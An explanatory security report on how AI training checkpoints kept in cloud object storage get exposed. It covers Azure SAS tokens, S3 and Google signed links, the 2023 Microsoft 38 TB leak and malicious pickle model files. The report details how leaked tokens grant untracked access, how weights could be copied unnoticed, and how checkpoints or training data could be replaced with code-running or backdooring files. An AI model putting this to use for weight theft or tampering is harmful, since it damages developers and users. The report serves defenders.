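# How AI model checkpoints in cloud storage are exposed: shared access tokens, missing access logs and encryption ransomware

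## How checkpoints are kept in cloud object storage

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model. It holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, and may also hold everything else a developer needs to resume training. Developers save checkpoints throughout a training run, and some of the largest developers, including OpenAI, keep them in cloud object storage next to their training data. Object storage serves files over web requests. Unless the owner has added further restrictions, any request with a valid key or signed link succeeds, no matter who sends it or from where. This led to the exposure of 38 terabytes of Microsoft's AI research data, which lasted until 2023, and has allowed attackers to extort customers by re-encrypting their data with a key only the attackers hold. The major cloud providers also do not record who reads a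 stored object unless the customer asks them to, so an owner may be unable to tell afterwards what an intruder took.

### Objects, buckets and storage accounts

The three main services are Amazon S3, run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud Storage, and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. An object is a file stored with a name and some descriptive data. In S3 and Google Cloud Storage, objects sit in top-level containers called buckets. Azure adds a level above this. Microsoft's *Azure Blob Storage REST API* describes storage accounts that hold containers, which in turn hold blobs, Azure's word for objects. The extra level matters for security because either of a storage account's two account keys opens every container in the account.

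A program reads an object by sending a web request with the object's name, and writes one by sending a request with the name and the new contents. Writing to a name already in use replaces the existing object, unless the customer has turned on versioning, which keeps the earlier copies.

Configuring storage is separate from reading or writing the data in it. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* explains that a customer creates a storage account through the control plane and reads and writes its data through the data plane. Permissions and logs broadly follow this division. An administrator can manage a bucket without permission to open its files, and logs separate management events from data events. However, some management permissions can also give access to data. Tenable, a security company, gives the example of the Azure permission to list a storage account's keys. Azure classes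 it as a management permission, but anyone who holds it can fetch a key and then read or change the data.

### What a checkpoint contains, and its size

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains models on clusters of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 GPUs. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checkpoint there contains the model's parameters (its weights), the optimizer state, metadata, and the state of the data loader, which records how far training has got through the data.

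The optimizer is the algorithm that sets how far each weight moves after each batch of data. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (the direction and size of the correction indicated by each batch) and one of their squares. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), this optimizer state makes up most of a checkpoint, and developers need it to resume training.

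Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, give the usual accounting. The model computes with 16-bit weights, which take 2 bytes each. Adam also needs a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and its two 32-bit averages, at 4 bytes apiece, which adds 12. For a model with Φ weights, then:

checkpoint size = 2Φ + (4 + 4 + 4)Φ = 14Φ bytes

For a model with a trillion weights, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes (TB) and the full training state takes up 14 TB. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers the weights in about 27 minutes.

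| What someone copies | Bytes per weight | Size at a trillion weights | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2 | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Weights and optimizer state | 14 | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |

The 14 TB figure is approximate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, puts the checkpoint of its trillion-parameter test model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. OpenSFS (2026) lists 18 TB for the trillion-parameter model in the same benchmark. The choice of optimizer can also reduce the size. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) used an optimizer called Muon, which keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. A trillion-weight model trained with Muon throughout would need about 10 TB.

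A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the weights, which make up a seventh of the full checkpoint. Extracting them is routine. Chen and colleagues describe evaluation jobs at ByteDance that fetch the parameters from a training checkpoint, discard the optimizer state and save the result in a standard format ready for use. The speed of a copy is probably limited by the connection at the receiving end rather than by the storage service. In December 2025 Microsoft showed a single storage account delivering more than 50 terabits per second, a rate at which 2 TB takes about a third of a second.

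### Why training jobs copy checkpoints to shared storage

Large training runs are often interrupted. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Because all the GPUs in a run usually work in lockstep, one failed part can stop the whole job, and all work since the last checkpoint is lost. MLCommons uses a rule of thumb that a failure should erase no more than about 5 percent of the work done between failures, which means saving roughly 20 checkpoints per expected failure. On a cluster the size of Meta's, with 16,000 accelerators and nearly eight failures a day, that comes to 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. With 100,000 accelerators, the same calculation comes to one every minute and a half.

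Some of those saves can stay on the machines doing the training. A copy in a machine's own memory survives a software crash, and a copy in a neighbouring machine's memory survives the loss of one machine. Han and colleagues note that only remote storage is left when a whole rack loses power, and they name Amazon S3 as one place where training systems keep that last copy.

Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, analysed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 production runs, each on more than 1,024 GPUs. He works for VAST Data, which sells the storage those runs used, and his data covered only the checkpoints that reached it. The data suggested to him that developers save checkpoints often to local drives and copy them to shared storage less often. In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint arrived every 40 minutes and took a median of 3.6 minutes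 to copy.

OpenAI appears to send checkpoints to object storage more often than that. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025), OpenAI's training jobs save their state to Azure Blob Storage every few minutes, and researchers restore from there after a failure or return to an earlier point to try different settings. The same service holds the training data. OpenAI moves data at 10 terabits per second and can keep an exabyte (a million terabytes) in a single storage account. Under the earlier limit of 100 petabytes per account, it would have had to split that much data among ten accounts and track what each one held. Microsoft published this customer story to promote the product, though the figures are specific and the story quotes a named OpenAI storage manager.

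Putting everything in one account creates a security risk that the customer story leaves out. Anyone with a key to that account can open all the data, whereas a key to one of ten accounts would open only a tenth of it. OpenAI may well not use account keys, since Microsoft mentions only role-based access control, which assigns permissions to named identities.

It is hard to say how many large developers work as OpenAI does. ByteDance keeps its checkpoints in the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), a storage system it runs itself. Chen and colleagues report checkpoints of about 1 to 5 TB for some of its models and 5 to 10 TB for others, saved every 200 or 500 training steps, which works out to about one save every 28 minutes for the large text model. The earlier *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes keeping checkpoints in machines' memory and local drives to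 avoid depending on remote storage, after the company had recorded 1,104 HDFS errors. Object storage seems to be becoming more common, however. MLCommons added it to its storage benchmark in version 3.0, and about one-sixth of the submissions used it, according to StorageNewsletter's *MLCommons Releases New MLPerf Storage v3.0 Benchmark Results*.

Training teams keep old checkpoints and routinely read checkpoints in bulk, and both habits affect what an intruder would find in any kind of storage. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) followed a 504-GPU cluster for 55 days and counted 523 checkpoint saves. Over that time, the data on the cluster's shared file storage grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. At ByteDance, 19 training projects ran 3,589 evaluations in 30 days, and a single evaluation of one large model pulled about 2.6 TB from another data centre.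 Stealing a trillion-weight model would mean copying less than that, 2 TB, so the volume of a theft would probably not stand out in a store with this sort of traffic.

### Two ways in

S3 objects are private by default, according to AWS's *Sharing objects with presigned URLs*, so a stranger needs some form of permission to read one. Usually, a person signs in to a user account or a program uses a service account, and the cloud checks what that identity may do before answering the request. An administrator can narrow the identity's permissions or disable it. Someone who steals a service account's key can pose as that account, but the cloud still checks the account's permissions.

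The other route is a bearer credential, a secret that works for whoever presents it. Azure's account keys are bearer credentials, and so are signed links, which are web addresses that carry a cryptographic signature and grant specified access to stored objects. Azure's version of a signed link is the shared access signature, or SAS token. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes its signed links as "bearer tokens that grant access to those who possess them", though a link can grant no more access than its creator has. Signed links are popular because they are convenient. A researcher can use one to send a dataset to a colleague at another institution who has no account with the cloud provider. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report* lists web page code, log files and insecure transmission as ways that signed links leak, and an outsider who finds one can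 use it until it expires.

### What encryption at rest protects against

Cloud providers encrypt stored data automatically, but this gives limited protection against a leaked access key or link. Amazon S3 has encrypted every new object by default since January 2023. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default* explains that the service encrypts each object with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a root key. Azure also encrypts everything in a storage account, according to Microsoft's *Storage account overview*. This is server-side encryption, in which the service encrypts data as it writes to disk and decrypts it when someone with permission requests it. It protects the data if someone steals a drive from the data centre, but not from a reader with valid access, because the service decrypts the data for them. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* states that a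 signed link works the same way whether or not the object is encrypted. If customers keep the encryption keys in a key management service (KMS), a reader needs permission to use the key as well as permission to read the object. If they encrypt the data themselves before uploading it, the cloud provider can only hand over the encrypted version. OpenAI adds its own encryption to Azure's, according to Microsoft, and if it does so before upload, a stolen link to its checkpoints would be of little use without OpenAI's key.

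### Theft, replacement and loss of access

An intruder's permissions determine what they can do, and read permission is enough to steal a checkpoint. The owner may not notice, because the original stays in place and training continues. The 27 minutes worked out above is for a thief who downloads the weights over their own connection. It is quicker to have the cloud copy the data directly from one customer's storage to another's. Google Cloud warns that an attacker with permission to create transfer jobs could use them to send a bucket's contents to a bucket they control.

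Anyone with write permission can replace stored files. Google Cloud describes an attacker who swaps a valid checkpoint for a malicious one that runs code when a production system loads it. An attacker could also restore an older version of a model, or alter stored training data so that the next model learns a hidden behaviour. Replacement can be harder to spot than deletion because a file with the right name is still in the right place.

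Owners can lose access to their data through deletion or encryption. Disabling or deleting a key in a KMS makes every object encrypted with it unreadable. Amazon S3 also has an option called SSE-C, which encrypts an object with a key that the requester supplies and S3 does not keep. Extortionists have used SSE-C to lock owners out of their own data. A developer that loses its checkpoints this way has to restart from whatever copy survives elsewhere, and Microsoft puts the cost of lost training time at up to millions of dollars a day.

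## How signed storage links grant access

A signed link contains its terms of access and a signature proving that someone with the right key approved them. When a request arrives, the storage service reads the terms from the link, checks the signature and serves the file, without needing a record of the link.

Azure has three kinds of signed link, or SAS token. The broadest is the account SAS, which dates from 2015 and can grant access to a whole storage account. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a 2023 report by the cloud security company Wiz, called it the most popular kind. The link that exposed Microsoft's research data was an account SAS.

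### The fields of an account SAS

The link below is invented and its signature is not valid. It omits the https prefix and has line breaks added to separate the fields.

```
examplelab.blob.core.windows.net/checkpoints/step-40000.ckpt
?sv=2022-11-02
&ss=b
&srt=sco
&sp=rl
&st=2026-12-01T09:00:00Z
&se=2026-12-08T09:00:00Z
&sip=203.0.113.10-203.0.113.20
&spr=https
&sig=THIS-IS-NOT-A-VALID-SIGNATURE
```

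The first line is the file's address, which gives the storage account (examplelab), the container (checkpoints) and the file name. Everything after the question mark is the SAS token. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* defines the token's fields as follows.

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sv | 2022-11-02 | Version of the storage service's rules that applies |
| ss | b | Services: Blob Storage only. Queues, tables and file shares have their own letters |
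| srt | sco | Resource types: the service as a whole (s), containers (c) and objects (o) |
| sp | rl | Permissions: read (r) and list (l). Others include write (w), create (c) and delete (d) |
| st | 1 December 2026 | Start time (optional) |
| se | 8 December 2026 | Expiry time (required) |
| sip | A range of 11 addresses | Internet addresses that may use the link (optional) |
| spr | https | Encrypted connections only (optional) |
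| sig | Not valid | The signature |

Azure applies each permission to the chosen resource types and ignores it where it does not apply. In this example, "list" applied to the service lets the holder see the names of all the containers in the account. Applied to containers, it lets them see the names of the files inside. "Read" applied to objects lets them download any of those files. The address points to one checkpoint, but the token gives access to everything in the account's Blob Storage. With only read permission on objects, the holder could still have downloaded any file in the account, but would have needed to know its name first.

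A signed link with "create" permission lets its holder add new files but not overwrite existing ones, whereas "write" permission allows both. A lab that wants a partner to upload data could grant only "create" so that the partner could not replace existing checkpoints.

Leaving out an optional field makes the token more permissive. A token without a start time works immediately, and one without an address range works from any IP address. If the signer leaves out the protocol field, Azure also accepts unencrypted connections, where an eavesdropper could read the whole link.

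The address range is the only field in an account SAS that restricts where someone can use the token. According to Microsoft, requests from within the same Azure region always travel over private addresses, so a token limited to a public address range fails for those requests. A training cluster in the same region as its storage therefore cannot use this protection, and Microsoft recommends restricting access through a virtual network instead.

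### How the signature works

To sign a token, a program first writes out the account name and the fields in a fixed order, one to a line. Microsoft calls this text the string-to-sign. For the invented link it would be:

```
examplelab
rl
b
sco
2026-12-01T09:00:00Z
2026-12-08T09:00:00Z
203.0.113.10-203.0.113.20
https
2022-11-02
(an empty line, for an optional encryption setting)
```

The program then computes:

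signature = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(account key, string-to-sign))

SHA-256 is a hash function. It turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, and even a tiny change to the text produces an unrelated number. Anyone can compute a plain hash, so a plain hash could not prove that the account's owner had approved the text. HMAC solves this by mixing a secret key into the calculation:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

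Here H is the hash function, K is the key (padded to a standard length), m is the message, and opad and ipad are two fixed patterns of bytes. The symbol ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. The second round of hashing prevents forgeries that add text to the end of a signed message. With SHA-256, if the signature were simply H(K ‖ m), someone who had one valid signature could compute a valid signature for the longer message without knowing the key. Base64 then writes the result as 44 ordinary characters, some of which must be escaped in a web address.

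When a request arrives, Azure rebuilds the string-to-sign from the fields in the link, computes the HMAC with its own copy of the account key, and compares the result with the signature in the link. If someone changes the expiry from 2026 to 2051, the string changes and the old signature no longer matches. Computing the new signature requires the account key, and the chance of guessing the signature is one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷. Deleting the address range also invalidates the signature, because it leaves an empty line in the string where the signer had a range.

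However, the string-to-sign for an account SAS includes the name of the storage account but not the name of the container or file. The holder of the example link could replace "checkpoints/step-40000.ckpt" with the path to any other file in the account, and the signature would still match. Microsoft mentions that the same token works with a different address. This is by design, since an account SAS is meant to cover an account, but it is easy to miss because the link appears to lead to a single file.

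### No record, no expiry limit and no way to cancel one link

Anyone who has the account key can sign a token offline, without involving Azure. Wiz found that even in Azure's own web console, the browser downloads the account key and computes the signature itself. Azure therefore logs no event when someone creates a token and stores no object to represent it.

Microsoft security staff Azed, Dreymann and P (2025) also write in *Cloud forensics* that the logs do not show when someone generated a SAS token. An administrator cannot look up how many valid links exist for an account, who made them or what they open. Logs of token use can reveal some of these links, but only if the customer has turned the logs on and someone has used the token.

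Anyone who can fetch the account key can create these tokens. According to Azed and colleagues, that covers account owners, contributors and any other role with permission to list keys. Account keys never expire, so someone who copied a key a year ago can still sign new tokens with it, even after leaving the company, unless an administrator has replaced the key. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers create SAS tokens with broad permissions as a way back into accounts they have broken into. Disabling the user account that the intruder first took over would not cancel such a token.

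Every account SAS must have an expiry date, but by default the signer can choose any date. Wiz reported in 2023 that there was no upper limit and that organizations often used very long lifetimes. The token in the Microsoft incident was valid until 2051. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* explains that the owner of a storage account can now set a maximum lifetime for all three kinds of SAS token. In its default mode, the policy only warns people who create longer-lived tokens and logs the tokens' use if logging is on. Azure refuses the tokens only if the owner switches the policy to "Block".

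Cancelling a SAS token early is difficult because Azure keeps no copy of it to delete. Azure accepts the token's signature until the expiry date unless the account key changes, so the owner has to replace the key. This cancels every other SAS token signed with that key and, as Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* warns, cuts off any program that uses the key directly. If a lab's training jobs save checkpoints with the same key that signed a leaked link, replacing the key would stop those saves until someone gave the jobs the new one. This gives owners a reason to delay, and the leaked link keeps working while they do.

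Each storage account has two keys, so a team can avoid an interruption by moving its programs to the second key before replacing the first. But replacing a key invalidates only the tokens signed with it, and no field in an account SAS identifies the signing key. Wiz notes that storage logs can show which key signed a token if the customer has enabled them. Without logs, an owner who has found a leaked link can replace one key and test whether the link still works, or replace both.

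### Service and user delegation tokens

The second kind, the service SAS, is also signed with the account key but covers less. It gives access to resources in one storage service, and in Blob Storage a single token can cover at most one container. The signature covers the path, so the holder cannot use the token for a different container. Otherwise, a plain service SAS has the same problems as an account SAS. Its creator signs it without contacting Azure, it can last for decades unless the owner has set a limit, and cancelling it means replacing the account key.

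A service SAS can also use a stored access policy, a named set of terms (start time, expiry and permissions) that the owner saves on a container. The token contains the policy's name instead of the terms, and Azure looks up the terms each time someone uses the link. If the owner deletes the policy, every token that refers to it stops working, and the account key doesn't have to change. The owner can also shorten the expiry or remove write permission from links already shared. Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy* says a new or changed policy can take up to 30 seconds to take effect.

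Each container can have only five stored access policies. A lab that shares a container with eight partners would have to put some of them on the same policy, and those partners would lose access together if the lab revoked it. Using a policy is also optional. Someone with the account key can sign a service SAS that does not refer to one, or an account SAS, which cannot refer to one. Stored access policies therefore help a team manage the links it knows about, but they do little against links created by a careless colleague or an intruder.

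The third kind, the user delegation SAS, is signed with a temporary key instead of the account key. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes the steps. The creator signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and requests the key from Azure. The key can last up to seven days. The creator's program then uses it to sign tokens with the same HMAC-SHA256 calculation as before. The string-to-sign is longer and includes the path to the container or file and the identity of the person who requested the key.

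This ties the token to a person, and the holder of the link can do only what both the token and its creator's own permissions allow:

effective permissions = permissions in the token ∩ permissions of its creator

If a researcher with read-only access creates a user delegation SAS token that grants reading and writing, the holder can still only read. Azure checks the creator's permissions each time someone uses the token, so removing the researcher's role also disables the researcher's tokens. Revoking the temporary key also cancels a token, and Microsoft calls this the quickest method. Both methods can take some time to work because Azure caches keys and role assignments. If nobody cancels the token, it stops working when the temporary key expires, within seven days. The token cannot list the containers in an account, so a stranger who found it could not use it to explore the rest of the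 account.

Creating a user delegation SAS can leave a partial trace. Azed and colleagues show that if the customer has turned on storage logs, they record the request for the temporary key and the name of the user who made it. But one key can sign any number of tokens, and the signing still happens on the user's machine. The log entry therefore shows that a researcher was able to create links that week, but not how many they created or for which files. If a link leaks, whoever finds it can trace it to its creator, because the token contains an identifier for that person.

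Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* recommends the user delegation SAS wherever a customer needs SAS tokens. Microsoft extended it twice in early 2026. In January, *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026) announced that it was available for those three services as well as Blob Storage. This makes little difference to checkpoints in Blob Storage, but teams that also use the other services have one less reason to keep signing tokens with account keys.

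The second change matters more for leaked links. In February 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a public preview of tokens that work only for a named user. The creator puts the recipient's identity in the token, and the recipient must sign in to Entra ID to use it. The recipient can belong to another organization if the storage account's owner allows this. Such a token is no longer a bearer credential, because anyone who finds the link must also sign in as the recipient. The recipient needs an Entra ID identity, which removes some of the convenience that makes signed links popular. The restriction is also optional, and an account SAS still works for anyone who holds it.

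### Signed links on Amazon S3 and Google Cloud

Amazon calls its signed links presigned URLs. A user or program signs each link with its own AWS credentials, and the signature covers one operation on one object, such as downloading a file. Changing the file name in the link invalidates the signature. A team sharing a checkpoint split into a thousand files would therefore need a thousand links, and a thief who found one link could download only one file.

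Signed links to Amazon S3 have a much shorter maximum lifetime than an account SAS. According to AWS, links created in the S3 console last at most 12 hours, and those created with its command-line tool or programming libraries last up to seven days. Many expire sooner, because a link stops working when the credentials used to sign it expire. Programs on Amazon's rented machines typically use credentials that last about six hours. The seven-day limit applies to the current signing method, Signature Version 4, but AWS still accepts an older method in some regions and recommends that customers block it.

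S3 checks the time only when a request arrives, so a download that begins just before the link expires can continue afterwards. For a file of several terabytes, access could last for hours beyond the expiry time. If the connection drops after the link expires, the client cannot resume the download with the same link.

AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) describes another gap in the time limit. The seven days run from a date that the signer's computer supplies, and the signer can enter a future date. S3 refuses the link until close to that date, then accepts it if the credentials are still valid. This makes little difference with temporary credentials, which expire within 36 hours. Permanent credentials do not expire, so someone who has them could prepare links that start working months later. Deactivating the credentials also cancels those links.

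AWS, like Azure, has no record of someone creating a signed link. Signing is a calculation based on a published standard, so AWS can neither limit it nor log it. An owner cannot cancel a single S3 link directly. AWS instead lets the owner remove the signer's permissions, revoke temporary credentials issued before a certain time, or deactivate a permanent access key. Each of these can also affect the signer's other work, but the disruption is usually smaller than from replacing an Azure account key because it is confined to one user or role. An owner can also move the file, since an S3 download link stops working when no file has that name. Moving the file would not stop someone with the invented Azure account SAS above, who could list the account's contents and find it again.

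Google Cloud's signed URLs are similar to Amazon's. The signer is usually a service account, and Google Cloud says that a link works until it expires or the owner rotates the key used to sign it. The sample code in *独自のプログラムを使用した V4 署名プロセス*, the Japanese version of Google Cloud's guide to signing links with your own program, does not create links that last more than seven days. The code signs the link on the user's machine with a key from a downloaded file, so Google has no record of the link being created.

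People without the service account's key can also create links through Google. The signBlob permission lets a user ask Google to sign data on behalf of a service account, and Google Cloud warns that an attacker could use it to make links to files they have no permission to read. In this case Google receives the signing request, so it can log it.

| Kind of link | Signed with | Most that one link can open | Longest life | How to cancel it early | Trace of its creation |
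|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure account SAS | Account key | The whole storage account | No limit by default | Replace the account key | None |
| Azure service SAS | Account key | One container, in Blob Storage | No limit by default | Delete its stored access policy, if it has one; otherwise replace the account key | None |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Temporary key obtained through Entra ID | One container, in Blob Storage | 7 days | Revoke the temporary key or remove the creator's role | The request for the key, if logging is on |
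| Amazon S3 presigned URL | Credentials of an AWS user or role | Usually one object | 7 days | Disable the credentials or remove the signer's permissions | None |
| Google Cloud signed URL | Key of a service account | Usually one object | 7 days | Rotate the signing key | None if signed locally |

Amazon and Google share several of Azure's weaknesses. Anyone who has one of their links can use it for any number of downloads until it expires. AWS states that presigned requests have no single-use feature, so a customer who needs one has to build it separately. Neither company can give an owner a list of the links in circulation, and cancelling one link usually means cancelling others.

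A leaked account SAS can expose every file in a storage account for decades, whereas a leaked S3 link typically exposes one file for a week or less. Azure customers can avoid the worst of this problem by using a user delegation SAS, which is much closer to the Amazon and Google designs. But as long as a storage account accepts signatures made with its account keys, the older kinds of token will still work, regardless of the team's official practice.

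### Why an open account can look private

Turning off anonymous access in Azure blocks requests that carry no credential, but it does not disable SAS tokens. A stranger who enters only a file's address gets an error. If the stranger adds a valid SAS token to that address, the request carries a credential and Azure serves the file. Microsoft lists anonymous access and SAS tokens as separate ways to reach stored data.

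An administrator reviewing the account in the console would probably check the anonymous access setting and the list of people with roles on the account. Signing a link changes neither, and the console cannot display the token because Azure has no record of it. This is why Wiz could describe the exposed Microsoft account as private. Azed and colleagues note that Entra ID's sign-in logs do not record the use of SAS tokens either. The console can show any stored access policies and whether the account accepts signatures made with account keys. If the account does accept them, the administrator has to allow for the possibility that someone has signed a link that still works.

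The same is true of a private S3 bucket. AWS lists as an advantage that presigned URLs grant access without any change to the bucket's policy, but this also means that the policy doesn't show that they exist. A scanner that tests for public storage by sending requests without credentials would report both the Azure account and the S3 bucket as closed.

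## The 2023 exposure of Microsoft AI research data

In June 2023, researchers at Wiz were scanning the internet for misconfigured cloud storage when they found an account SAS on GitHub, a site where software developers publish code. The token was part of a download link in robust-models-transfer, a public repository belonging to Microsoft's AI research division. Microsoft's researchers had posted the link so that others could download image-recognition models, but the token also gave anyone who read the page full control of the storage account that held the models.

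### How a download link opened the whole account

The models came from a 2020 paper, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, in which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate distortions of a picture. These classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones, but the team found that they are often a better starting point for learning a new task. Other researchers needed the models to use this finding, so the repository gave an Azure Blob Storage address for downloading them.

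According to Wiz, the token in that address covered the whole storage account and allowed anyone who had it to read, overwrite and delete files. Someone downloading a model could therefore open the rest of the account by changing the address.

| Date | Event | Days since the link went public |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | A commit to GitHub publishes the link, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 | 0 |
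| 6 October 2021 | An update moves the expiry date to 6 October 2051 | 443 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft | 1,067 |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft invalidates the token | 1,069 |
| 7 July 2023 | A new link replaces the old one on GitHub | 1,082 |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft completes its internal investigation | 1,122 |
| 18 September 2023 | Wiz and Microsoft publish their accounts | 1,155 |

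The update in October 2021 came one day after the first token expired. The new expiry date required a new signature, so someone with access to the account key must have made a new token. Probably the download had stopped working and someone wanted to fix it permanently. Without the new token, the exposure would have ended when the first one expired, after 442 days.

The link could have exposed any file in the account for at most 1,069 days, from the first commit to the invalidation. Some files may have been exposed for less time. Wiz does not say when the private data arrived in the account or whether the 2020 token had the same broad permissions as the one it found in 2023.

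### What the account held

Besides the models meant for the public, the account held 38 TB of private data. Someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied all of it in about eight and a half hours. Wiz found disk backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, private keys, other secrets and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages sent by 359 employees.

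The exposed files were research data and personal backups. Neither company reports finding the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) in the account, and none are known to have been there. The case matters for checkpoint storage because a research team kept public models in the same account as private files, and one token gave access to everything in it.

The secrets in the backups could have made the exposure worse, since a working password or key can open other systems. Microsoft (2023) states that the incident put no other internal services at risk but does not explain how it reached that conclusion. It describes the two people as former employees, so their own passwords had presumably stopped working by the time Microsoft investigated. But it does not say when they left, and they may still have worked there for part of the three years. Private keys and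 shared passwords can also remain valid after the person who stored them has left.

### Where Wiz and Microsoft disagree

The two accounts agree on most of the events but not on the cause. Microsoft found no vulnerability in Azure Storage or in the SAS feature. In its account, a researcher inadvertently published a link that granted too much access. It also said that SAS tokens need careful handling, like any other secret. Microsoft found that the link had exposed no customer data and told customers they did not need to act.

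Wiz blames the exposure on the use of account SAS tokens for sharing data. It considers these tokens unsafe for sharing outside an organization because administrators cannot track them, and it recommends handling them as carefully as the account key.

Microsoft is right that Azure worked as designed. The link showed the token's permissions and expiry date, so anyone who knew how to read the fields could have seen that the token allowed deletion and lasted until 2051.

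Much of the advice in Microsoft's post does not suit this case. The post recommends that every SAS token expire within an hour, which is impractical for a link in a public repository that anyone is meant to be able to use at any time. It also suggests attaching tokens to a stored access policy, which account SAS tokens do not support. A team that followed this advice would have to stop using account SAS tokens for public downloads, as Wiz also recommends.

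According to Microsoft's post, the company's scanning system had detected the link in robust-models-transfer, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. The system regularly rescans the full history of all public repositories that belong to Microsoft or its affiliates. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause of the error, but doesn't say what the cause was or when the scanner found the link. The link may have looked harmless because it led to a model that Microsoft wanted people to download.

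GitHub runs a separate check on public code using detection rules from Microsoft. Before the incident, this check looked for Azure links to sensitive content such as disk images and private keys. Microsoft afterward extended it to flag any SAS token whose permissions or lifetime might be excessive.

I think the evidence favours Wiz on whether organizations should share data this way. Microsoft built the feature, scanned its own repositories for misuse and still left the link in place until an outside company reported it. Most Azure customers have fewer ways to catch the same mistake.

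### Whether anyone else used the link

Neither post says whether anyone besides Wiz used the link to reach the private data. In TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*, a Microsoft spokesperson said, "Our investigation did not identify any other unintended access."

This is reassuring only if Microsoft had records that would have shown such access, and it has not said whether the account logged who read its files. Any logs would also have been hard to interpret, because people had been using the same token for three years to download the models, as Microsoft intended. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link.

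People who downloaded the published models also cannot learn from Microsoft's post that the token gave write access, or whether anyone checked the models for changes.

### Replacing a model with one that runs code

The repository told users to download a model file and load it with a script. Wiz points out that the files, which had the extension .ckpt, used pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. (Wiz calls .ckpt a TensorFlow format, but these were PyTorch models. PyTorch's standard save function uses pickle.)

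A pickle file is in effect a small program. It contains a sequence of instructions that Python carries out one at a time to rebuild the saved object (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*). Some instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists. Others import a named function and call it with inputs from the file. A legitimate model file might call a function that reads the model's weights from disk, but an attacker can write a file that calls a function to run commands on the computer.

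The commands run as the file loads, before the user gives the model any input, and have the same access as the program that loads it. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

With the Microsoft token, an attacker could have put malicious code into models that researchers were already downloading on Microsoft's instructions. The attacker would not have had to persuade people to choose a malicious model, as they would after uploading one to a public site. The computers that load such models may also hold credentials for other cloud storage, so the attack could have spread to other labs' data. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

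### What safer formats and loaders fix

The most thorough fix is a file format that cannot contain instructions. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file has a header of up to 100 megabytes that describes the model's arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. A program loading the file reads the numbers into memory and does not call any function named in the file.

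Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face. In April 2026 it moved to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch. The Safetensors developers are working with the PyTorch team on using the format within PyTorch.

Pickle has become less common in new models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study included repositories of any age. Older pickle files remain in use, and developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version next to it. Both studies cover only public models, so they do not show how often AI developers use pickle for their own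 training checkpoints.

The models in the Microsoft case stayed in the old format. The upload history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) shows that they were uploaded to Hugging Face on 7 July 2023, the day the GitHub link changed. This was ten months after the release of safetensors, but the two model files named in that history still have the .ckpt extension.

People who have to load pickle files can use a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch added one as an opt-in feature in version 1.13, in late 2022, and made it the default in version 2.6. PyTorch users therefore didn't have this option for most of the time the Microsoft link was public.

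The restricted loader cannot open every legitimate model. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found 219 of them, or 15.4 percent, had at least one file the loader would reject. Some software libraries turn the protection off so their models will load. Kellas and colleagues built an alternative that works out a separate list of approved functions for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but loaded only 79.8 percent of the harmless ones.

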